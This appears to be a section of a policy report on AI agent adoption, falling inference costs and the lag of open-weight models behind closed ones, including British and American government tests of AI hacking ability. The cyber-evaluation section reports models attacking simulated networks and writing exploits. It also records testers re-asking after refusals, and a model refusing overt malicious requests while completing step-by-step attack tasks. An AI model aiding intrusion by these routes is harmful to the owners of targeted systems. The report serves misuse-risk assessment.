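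*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the old system inside the factories. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day even if most machines were idle, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the usual shafts and belts. In the same decade, some factories began to use several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. Group drive, as this was called, let owners shut down one department while the others kept working, and it typically reduced coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel was only about 0.5% to 3%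 of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving reduced total costs by less than 1%.

The big gains came when each machine had its own motor (unit drive). Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. With no shafts hanging from the roof, they could also install overhead cranes and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. Disappointed owners were probably less keen to report to engineering societies, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

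Unit drive was much better than group drive but did not become common until the 1920s. One reason was that it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, since each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put more weight on the old plants. A steam-driven factory that still worked was rarely worth replacing, and the full benefit of unit drive required a different building, ideally a single-storey one. Power from regional utilities also became much cheaper after 1914–1917. Investment was strong in the 1920s, and firms building new plants could design them around electric motors.

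Productivity then rose quickly. For about three decades, output in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David and Wright attribute only part of this to electricity. They also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe, real hourly wages that were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and firms becoming choosier about whom they hired. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* comes closer to isolating the effect of electricity by comparing individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that didn't, although better-run firms may have been the first to electrify.

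### When the infrastructure is already there

The internet took six years on average to reach a country, compared with 49 for electricity and 51 for the telephone. It could spread quickly partly because many early home users dialled in over existing telephone lines.

Generative AI had an even easier start, because people could use it on computers and phones they already owned. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), ChatGPT reached virtually every country within days, while the telegraph and the car took about four decades. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States generated more than 70% of the world's generative AI traffic at launch but only about 25% a month later. The WIPO report attributes the speed to the existing digital network and notes that electric cars, by contrast, need charging stations.

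Internet access is still uneven. In 2023, 5G reached 12% of Africans and 74% of Europeans, and a damaged undersea cable can disconnect much of a country. Many people may therefore be unable to use an agent that requires a steady connection and a subscription paid in dollars, even if it is available nearly everywhere.

Existing infrastructure doesn't remove every delay either. Farmers can sow genetically modified cotton in the fields they already have, yet it took about ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States. South Africa reached the same share in five years, partly because its approval procedures were simpler. But genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to regulatory approval. Most of the wait comes before the first sale, whereas a software company can usually release a product first and deal with regulators afterwards.

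### Problems with the historical record

Some of the invention dates are debatable. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric cars were on the roads before the First World War. Counting from those earlier cars would add more than 60 years to the lag, while counting from 2010, when their data on electric cars begin, would remove nearly all of it. The invention date of AI agents is similarly debatable, since it could be set at the first programs that planned their own actions, the first language models that used tools, or the first product the public could buy.

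Comin and Mestieri's sample leaves out failed technologies. They chose 25 technologies from a database of 104 because those 25 had broad coverage in rich and poor countries and good data on early growth. They then assumed that the 25 were representative of all the technologies of the period. This seems unlikely, since a technology that never caught on would hardly have broad coverage. The average lag therefore describes only technologies that succeeded, and it can't be used to estimate how likely agents are to succeed.

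The selection also makes recent technologies look faster to spread than they may turn out to be. The data on 4G end in 2023, 14 years after its launch, so they can't show a lag longer than 14 years, while the telegraph has had nearly two centuries to reach its slowest adopters. Lags were already falling for technologies from before 1990, so this can't fully explain the decline, but it is a reason not to extrapolate the steep recent drop.

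Fink and colleagues also discarded 43% of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. For 2G, they kept only 23 of 110 countries. Dropping bad estimates is reasonable, but the remaining countries may differ from the ones dropped. They also counted a lag as plausible even if it implied that a country had adopted a technology up to ten years before its invention.

The unit of measurement is perhaps the worst problem with applying these datasets to agents. They track countries year by year, but the price of a given AI ability falls several-fold within a year, and open-weight models may be only months behind closed ones. A national average can also be the same whether everyone uses a technology a little or a few people use it constantly. Almost everything in the sample is a physical machine, a network or a material, and nothing in it resembles a program that a company can switch on overnight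 for its existing paying customers.

### Which findings carry over to agents

The forty-year average doesn't apply to AI agents, and neither does the long head start that rich countries used to have. If a company sells an agent over the internet in a hundred countries, the agent becomes available in all of them on the same day. Where it isn't available, the company or a government probably decided against it.

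As with earlier technologies, how soon AI agents reach a country will almost certainly differ from how heavily they are used there. The internet reached countries quickly, but developing economies still use it less than half as intensively as advanced economies do. Counting the countries or people with access to agents will therefore give a government early warning that misuse is possible, but a poor measure of how much work agents are doing. Heavy use could also bring back the need for infrastructure. A person who wants one agent needs a phone, but a country that wants to run millions of them needs chips, data centres and electricity, which take time to build or money to rent abroad.

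Electrification is a reasonable guide to why firms may gain little at first. If a task makes up 3% of a firm's costs, an agent that does it for free saves at most 3%, just as cheaper power did little for a factory with the old layout. The forty years electrification took are a weaker guide to how long agents will take, because a factory owner had to abandon a building with years of useful life left, while an office can try an agent for a month and cancel. Rearranging software and job descriptions should be quicker than rebuilding a factory, though nobody knows by how much.

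For misuse, the most relevant part of this history may be who used electric motors first. Small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel, so by 1891 electricity was usually cheaper for anyone who needed only a little power, while large plants still did better with steam. In 1889 printers and publishers owned more than a quarter of the motor capacity in American manufacturing. A print shop could buy one small motor and benefit immediately, decades before the average factory had been rebuilt. Someone running scams from home is in much the same position, and could benefit from AI agents before large organizations have adapted to them.

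## What price records show about the cost of AI agents

The price of an AI agent largely determines when a fraudster working from home can profit from using one. Records of what AI developers charge go back to 2020, and most researchers who have studied them find that the price of a given level of ability falls over time. Published estimates of the decline range from less than twofold a year to more than seventyfold, with a few far higher. They differ mostly because the researchers priced different things.

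### Pricing a fixed level of ability

Researchers have to construct a price for GPT-4-level ability because nobody sells it as a separate product. They choose a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, did this for six benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which GPT-4 scored 33%.

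| Date | Cheapest model so far scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | \$37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | \$15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | \$6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | \$0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | \$0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | \$0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or roughly 27-fold a year. Epoch AI reports 40-fold a year for the same data because it fits a trend line through all the points, and the line starts above the first price and ends below the last. The decline was uneven, with a twelvefold drop in one week of 2024 and hardly any change in the last seven months.

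Across all the benchmarks and scores, Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. The top of that range matches the trend line for GPT-4o's score on the same science questions. The price of reaching that score fell about sixtyfold between May and December 2024, from \$7.50 to \$0.12. The trend line rests on only four models, and the 900 comes from extrapolating seven months to a full year. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest falls were recent and might not last, so the range is best treated as an early result.

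It also covers only the price per token. This is a poor guide to the cost of reasoning models, which developers began selling in late 2024, because these models write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

### Counting the whole bill

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with this by pricing the whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover GPQA Diamond, competition mathematics, and a set of real software problems called SWE-bench Verified. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

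$$\ln(\text{cost}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\!\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right) + \beta_2 t,$$

where $s$ is the model's score and $t$ is time in years. The middle term adjusts for the score, so $\beta_2$ gives the yearly change in cost among models that do equally well. A value of −1.6 means a fivefold fall each year, and −2.3 means a tenfold fall.

Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a careful buyer would ignore it. Among the remaining models, cost fell 5 to 10 times a year. With the dropped models included, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two. Of the three tests, the software problems are closest to an agent's work, but the researchers had only 21 price points for them, so that rate is much less certain. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of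 reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

The overall decline could come from better algorithms, cheaper chips or thinner profit margins. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which any company can host. Competition should keep the price of these models close to the cost of running them, so little of their price decline can come from shrinking margins. The researchers divided the decline for closed models by the decline for open-weight ones to estimate the effect of margins. They then divided the open-weight decline by the fall in chip prices and attributed the remainder, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

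Suppose that in a year closed models get 6 times cheaper, open-weight models 4 times, and chips 1.33 times (these figures are invented). Margins then account for a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) and algorithms for a factor of 3 (4 ÷ 1.33). "Algorithms" here means every technical improvement apart from hardware, including better training data and distillation, which is training a small model to imitate a larger one. The method assumes that open-weight and closed models improve at the same technical pace. If closed developers have better secret methods, it counts some of their technical progress as a change in margins.

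### Why other estimates are so much higher or lower

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price per million tokens fell 600-fold, from \$60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to \$0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is about fourfold a year, and it understates the fall at constant quality because the later model is far better. Du also sorted models into three tiers by price. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, but showed no steady decline among flagship models. These rates are a poor measure of how quickly a fixed level of ability gets cheaper, because models change tiers as their prices change. The flagship tier includes only models that cost more than \$5 per million tokens, so a model that drops to \$4 leaves the tier instead of lowering its average.

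The tiers do show that the newest abilities can carry a large markup. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, cost \$15 per million input tokens, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then released a reasoning model at \$0.55. Du takes this as evidence that the high price reflected market power rather than the cost of reasoning. When a competitor arrives, such a markup can disappear in a day without any technical progress.

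At the high end, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that costs fall by a factor of 73 a year. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the paper during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, but the estimate is not MIRI's position. Like Gundlach and colleagues, Ruiloba Portilla counted the cost of a full test run, in this case of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The 73 is the median of the rates at different scores. Giving more weight to the better-fitting trend lines raises it to about 32,000, and then leaving out one score level, where the very expensive o1 distorts the line, lowers it to 27. The estimate varies too much with the choice of average to support a forecast.

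The most recent estimate that holds capability constant also shows the slowest price decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a method that economists have long applied to computers, whose quality also changes quickly. It combines scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability scale and estimates how list prices changed for models at the same point on that scale. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Other reasonable ways of building the scale give annual declines between 29% and 59%. Half of the decline came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models went on sale, and this price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

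| Source | What the researchers priced | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model at a given score | 9 to 900 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla | A full run of several benchmarks, cheapest model at a given score | 73 times (27 to 32,000) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A full run of one benchmark, among the best-value models | 5 to 10 times |
| Du | Tokens within a price tier | 1.6 to 1.9 times below flagship level |
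| Zhu | Tokens at equal capability, averaged over models on sale | 1.7 times |

Zhu's average includes many models that a careful buyer would never choose, so it should fall more slowly than the price of the best bargain. But that explains only part of the gap. In Zhu's data, the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability fell by 37% a year at one level and 57% at a higher one, well short of the 80% that a fivefold fall represents. The period probably matters too, since Gundlach and colleagues' data begin in spring 2024, just before a price war that Du dates to May of that year.

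The number of tokens per task may account for much of the rest. If new models solve the same problem with fewer tokens, an index of token prices doesn't capture the saving. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but had token counts from only one summer, and the results were compatible with either a rise or a fall. Zhu also cites a newer Epoch AI report, *The plunging price of thought*, in which Luke Emberson and David Roodman track the price of the cheapest way to complete a task across models, settings and token budgets. They find that this price has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. Zhu can't confirm or contradict that finding, because Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models on their list of cheapest options.

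The best available estimate is probably that the lowest price of reaching a fixed test score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This may overstate the decline in 2026, and it relies on test scores, which tend to make small, cheap models look better than they are in practice.

### Why the best agents are getting more expensive

The researchers who found these steep falls also found that the cost of running the leading models rises 3- to 18-fold each year. According to Gundlach and colleagues, roughly half of the progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending per test. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about \$3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

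Agents cost more because they work for longer. Bai and colleagues found that a coding agent uses about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about code, and that most of the cost comes from tokens the agent reads rather than those it writes. Better results tend to require more tokens. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test with 108 long computer tasks, GPT-5.5 fully completed about 14% while writing only about 37,000 tokens per task. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more by using more tokens, but it was far behind GPT-5.5 at the same number of tokens.

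Toby Ord asked whether agents were becoming more or less expensive relative to the people they might replace. If the tasks agents can do get three times longer each year and the cost of doing them also triples, agents stay as competitive with people as they were. If cost grows faster than that, he says, the best agents become like Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but not what is practical.

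*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) uses a METR chart that plots each agent's time horizon against the money spent on a task. For a human engineer the line is nearly straight, since an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job. For agents the line curves, because the length of the tasks they can do at first grows faster than spending, then more slowly, and eventually hardly at all. Ord calls the point where an agent's cost per hour of human work is lowest the "sweet spot".

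The agents cost between \$0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and \$40 an hour (o3) at their sweet spots, compared with \$120 an hour for the engineer. But an agent's sweet spot is usually at tasks much shorter than the longest it can manage. Grok 4's cost rose from \$0.40 to \$13 an hour by the time extra spending stopped helping. GPT-5 cost about \$13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and \$120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost \$350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, or \$525 for one attempt that fails half the time. Agents on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord took as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially.

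Ord cautions against relying too heavily on these figures. METR had apparently estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from the price of o1, so the true costs could be several times lower. The chart covers only a handful of models, the correlation is weak, and Ord did not plot cost against release date. Some agents also did not give their answers until the last moment, which distorts the ends of their curves.

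The calculation may also overstate the cost. An agent's time horizon depends partly on whether it succeeds at tasks longer than the horizon, so the budget must be large enough for those too. Suppose an agent with a two-hour horizon needs \$20 for its hardest four-hour tasks but only \$2 for a typical two-hour task. Dividing the \$20 budget by two hours gives \$10 an hour, although the typical two-hour task costs \$1 an hour. The comparison between sweet spots and full horizons is probably more reliable than the \$350 figure.

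### How long until an expensive ability becomes affordable

In February 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* He pointed out that every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available when it came out. Ord had therefore measured what a new ability costs at launch, and his data could not show how quickly it gets cheaper.

Denain gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Developers had trained models to reason more concisely, and they had better chips, software that used less computation per token, and small models distilled from large ones. Denain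 estimates very roughly that costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year overall. He concedes that Epoch AI's older price series is weak evidence for this, since it leaves out reasoning models and developers may have tuned cheap models to the tests.

Ord and Denain can both be right, because launch cost can rise while fixed-capability cost falls. What matters to a buyer is the delay between the two. If an ability costs $C_0$ at launch and gets $f$ times cheaper each year, it reaches a lower cost $C_1$ after

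$$T = \frac{\ln(C_0/C_1)}{\ln f} \text{ years}.$$

For o3, $C_0$ is \$350 an hour. Setting $C_1$ to the engineer's \$120 gives the time until the agent costs the same as a person, and setting it to \$12 gives the time until it costs a tenth as much.

| Fall in cost per year | Months until \$120 an hour | Months until \$12 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (Zhu) | 25 | 79 |
| 5 times | 8 | 25 |
| 10 times | under 6 | 18 |
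| 13 times (Emberson and Roodman) | 5 | 16 |

So even on Ord's high figure, an agent with o3's abilities should match an engineer's cost within about eight months and cost a tenth as much within about two years, if prices keep falling 5- to 10-fold a year. The first row is a pessimistic case, because Zhu measured tokens rather than finished work. Counting failed attempts doubles the starting cost, which adds about five months if prices fall fivefold a year. If o3 cost a third of Ord's figure, it matched the engineer from the start.

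O3 came out in April 2025, so by this calculation, the same work would cost about \$8 to \$24 an hour by December 2026. Nobody has measured that directly, but in office tests by Styles and Miller, a user in June 2026 could beat the best agent of 2024 for about a hundredth of its cost, which suggests that the estimate isn't wildly optimistic.

Even when an hour of agent work costs less than an hour of an engineer's, it may be less useful. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarised a trial of six models, including the two that top Epoch AI's capabilities index, on the organisation's own work tasks. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

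Rising launch costs also mean that each new ability takes longer to become affordable on a small budget. Suppose next year's best agent costs three times as much at launch as this year's, and both then get ten times cheaper each year. Next year's agent will take almost six months longer after launch to fall to any given price. At the least favourable ends of the ranges, where launch costs rise 18-fold a year and the cost of a fixed capability falls fivefold a year, it will take about 22 months longer. The deadline for protective measures, $t_{\text{cheap}}$, therefore comes later after launch for the most advanced abilities than for those that fraudsters can already afford.

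### What could slow the fall

The calculation assumes that prices keep falling at the same rate. They might not, partly because demand for tokens is growing faster than the supply of chips that produce them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates how many tokens a second the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce with Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight Chinese model. That capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed was growing about tenfold.

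Agents use up this capacity quickly. When a request contained 8,000 tokens of input, the chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, as can happen late in a long coding job, they could generate only 500 million. Output falls fortyfold because the chips must store a record of the whole input and use it to generate each new token. By May, Anthropic had cut users' quotas during busy hours.

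The tenfold figure is an imperfect guide to demand. Part of the growth came from new uses that cheaper models made worthwhile, and users might want far fewer tokens from a large model at a higher price. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise prices for the largest models, while everyday users move to smaller ones that soon match today's best.

More recent data on supply are somewhat better. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The new measure counts memory and the links between chips as well as calculation speed, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure from May. But if demand is still growing tenfold a year, the ratio of demand to this capacity more than doubles annually. Epoch AI also reported that month that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. The bottlenecks in 2025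 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and factories for either take time to build.

Only a severe chip shortage would stop costs from falling. If algorithms alone cut the computation for a given task threefold each year, the price of renting chips would have to triple every year to cancel the gain. If the rental price doubled once and then held steady, an ability whose cost was falling fivefold a year would reach a given price about five months later. But algorithmic gains could slow. Denain thinks there is probably a size below which a model can't be a good general agent, however well developers distil it, and heavily distilled models already seem more brittle.

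Prices may also be low because companies are accepting losses to win customers, but outsiders can't see enough of the accounts to know. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI charges programmers about twice what it costs to run its GPT models, and that Kimi K2.6 sells at close to cost. If that is right, neither price per token is below the running cost, though both may be too low to cover training the next model. Monthly subscriptions are more likely to lose money, because a heavy user can easily use more than the fee covers. The company can respond by tightening usage limits without changing the advertised price, and Zhu's index and most other price records would not show that change.

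New chips and any losses on cheap tokens both depend on investors' money. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to spend \$770 billion on capital projects that year, and that their first-quarter spending had matched the forecast almost exactly. Developers also spend heavily on compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly \$10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026. If investors pulled back, developers would probably raise prices or tighten usage limits, and fewer data centres would open in the following years.

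The chips already installed would keep running, and their owners might rent them out cheaply if demand also fell. Open-weight models would limit how far a closed developer could raise the price of older capabilities, since customers could switch to a company that hosts a comparable model at close to cost. Someone who needs only last year's capabilities for misuse would mainly be affected by changes in the price of renting chips.

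## How soon closed capabilities appear in downloadable models

Cheap chips help someone avoid a developer's safeguards only if a capable enough open-weight model is available to run on them. By most estimates, the best open-weight models are three to ten months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ because researchers use different tests and because it is hard to tell when one model has caught up with another.

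### Deciding when a model has caught up

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so on these scores K2.6 was at least five months behind. But both scores have margins of error of several points, so K2.6 could be the better model.

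To deal with this, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this rule, the average lag from January to late May 2026 was four months. When it instead required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months.

The gap in points fits the longer figure better. The best closed model led by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so that lead equals about seven months of progress. Roughly four months is a sensible figure for planning defences, because an open model might be as good by then, but the typical gap is probably closer to six or seven months.

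In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of about three months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later four-month figure lies inside that interval, so it is not good evidence that the lag grew. The lag has also varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model.

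Models small enough to run at home are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on one gaming card costing under \$2,500 trailed the best closed models by 6 to 12 months. The lag was 6 to 7 months on three sets of test scores and 12 months when people voted on which answers they preferred. These estimates assume that the model handles only about 8,000 tokens at a time, but an agent's history soon gets much longer. By Epoch AI's figures, storing 20,000 tokens of history would reduce the largest model that fits from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which alone would fill the memory of nearly 50 such cards. Most people who want to use it have to rent chips or pay a company that hosts it.

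### British and American tests of computer attacks

AISI's July 2026 study measured how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones in one dangerous ability, breaking into computers. AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as attacking a web application or working out how a finished program works. Someone like a data analyst could do the 18 easiest tasks, while the 8 hardest normally need more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

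AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps but then made little progress, and it finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the best open model it tested. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

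AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks. A model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long job, and AISI can't tell which from the test. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI tested only hacking, so the lag may be quite different for fraud or biology.

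The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model with different tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) borrows a method from school exams that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. A model of ability $\theta$ completes a task of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}.$$

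On CAISI's charts, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success, so if one model has a 50% chance at a task, a model 400 points better has a 91% chance. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, which put it four months behind. That lag matches AISI's result on short tasks. Its overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, which put it six months behind.

Safeguards barely hindered these tests. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI's testers asked again. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of CAISI's ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step.

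### Have open models matched the jump of April 2026?

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its July result could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same jumps. By December, open models had matched part of these gains, but none has matched all of them in the tests so far.

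The earliest claim of a match came within weeks, when SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 was as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. But an attacker must also write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. ExploitBench tests this skill on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

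Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, got closer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench. None of its exploits could run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. One of those closed models, a newer version of Mythos Preview, also solved a second network that no earlier model had solved, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Moonshot has since published K3's weights, TechInformed reports.

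The evidence on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is mixed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at building exploits. Epoch AI has a separate hacking index built from about fifteen benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on that index in October and matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement in mid-August, closed models reached that level in January or February, before the April jump.

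GLM-5.3 can nevertheless build serious exploits. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, so attackers can read the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a report from late October in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly \$1,000 each. K3 had failed at a similar task in July, although on a different browser and probably with a smaller budget.

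Two tests run by companies in November found even smaller gaps. The AI evaluation firm Vals had models break into two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's, the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27. The security firm A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications and gave each model the same leads to follow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than any of the closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A Security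 did not test Anthropic's models.

These tests probably overstate the open models' abilities somewhat, because planted flaws and small networks don't require the rare skill of writing a browser exploit from scratch. Open models have almost caught up on ordinary break-ins, but if GLM-5.3's place on the index is about right, April's hardest abilities have already been exclusive to closed models for longer than AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months.

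### What an attack costs with each kind of model

| Test | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: one run of 100 million tokens on a network | \$85 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6) | \$46 (GLM-5.2), \$1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| AISI: one short task that both models always solved | \$15.17 (Opus 4.6), \$12.50 (Opus 4.5) | \$6.12 (GLM-5.2), \$0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| Vals, reported by Mediafax: one attempt on a network | \$17 to \$46 (GPT-6 Sol) | \$2 to \$3 (DeepSeek) |
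| A Security, reported by Infosecurity Magazine: one confirmed flaw | \$9.54 to \$31.85 | \$10.49 (GLM-5.3), \$0.81 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |

DeepSeek's models are by far the cheapest in every test. Z.ai's prices are closer to those of closed models, and GLM-5.3 cost slightly more per flaw than the cheapest closed model. Comparing prices for the same number of tokens can also exaggerate the saving. V4-Pro was about 70 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 by that measure but about 45 times cheaper per solved task, presumably because it used more tokens per solved task.

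AISI calculated costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have differed. A Security counted only the cost of the agents that carried out the attacks, and a full scan would cost more. Still, a small criminal group could afford any of the costs in the table, so cost does little to delay this kind of misuse once the weights are public.

### Why the measured lag may be too short or too long

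| Source and date | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Analysis on an online forum, 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| The same analysis | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
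| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, as on public ones. Developers of open models probably tune them to public tests more heavily than developers of closed models do, either on purpose or by accidentally including the questions in the training data. CAISI's results fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 81% on the public SWE-bench Verified, but 42% to 78% on a private test that involved rewriting programs in another language. Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 grew less, from 12 points on the public test to 19 on the private one.

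Unreleased closed models also make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI can only rank models with enough public scores, and the leading developers don't always release their best models. For outside defenders, though, the time to prepare starts only when they can use a model, which may be well after its developer first had it.

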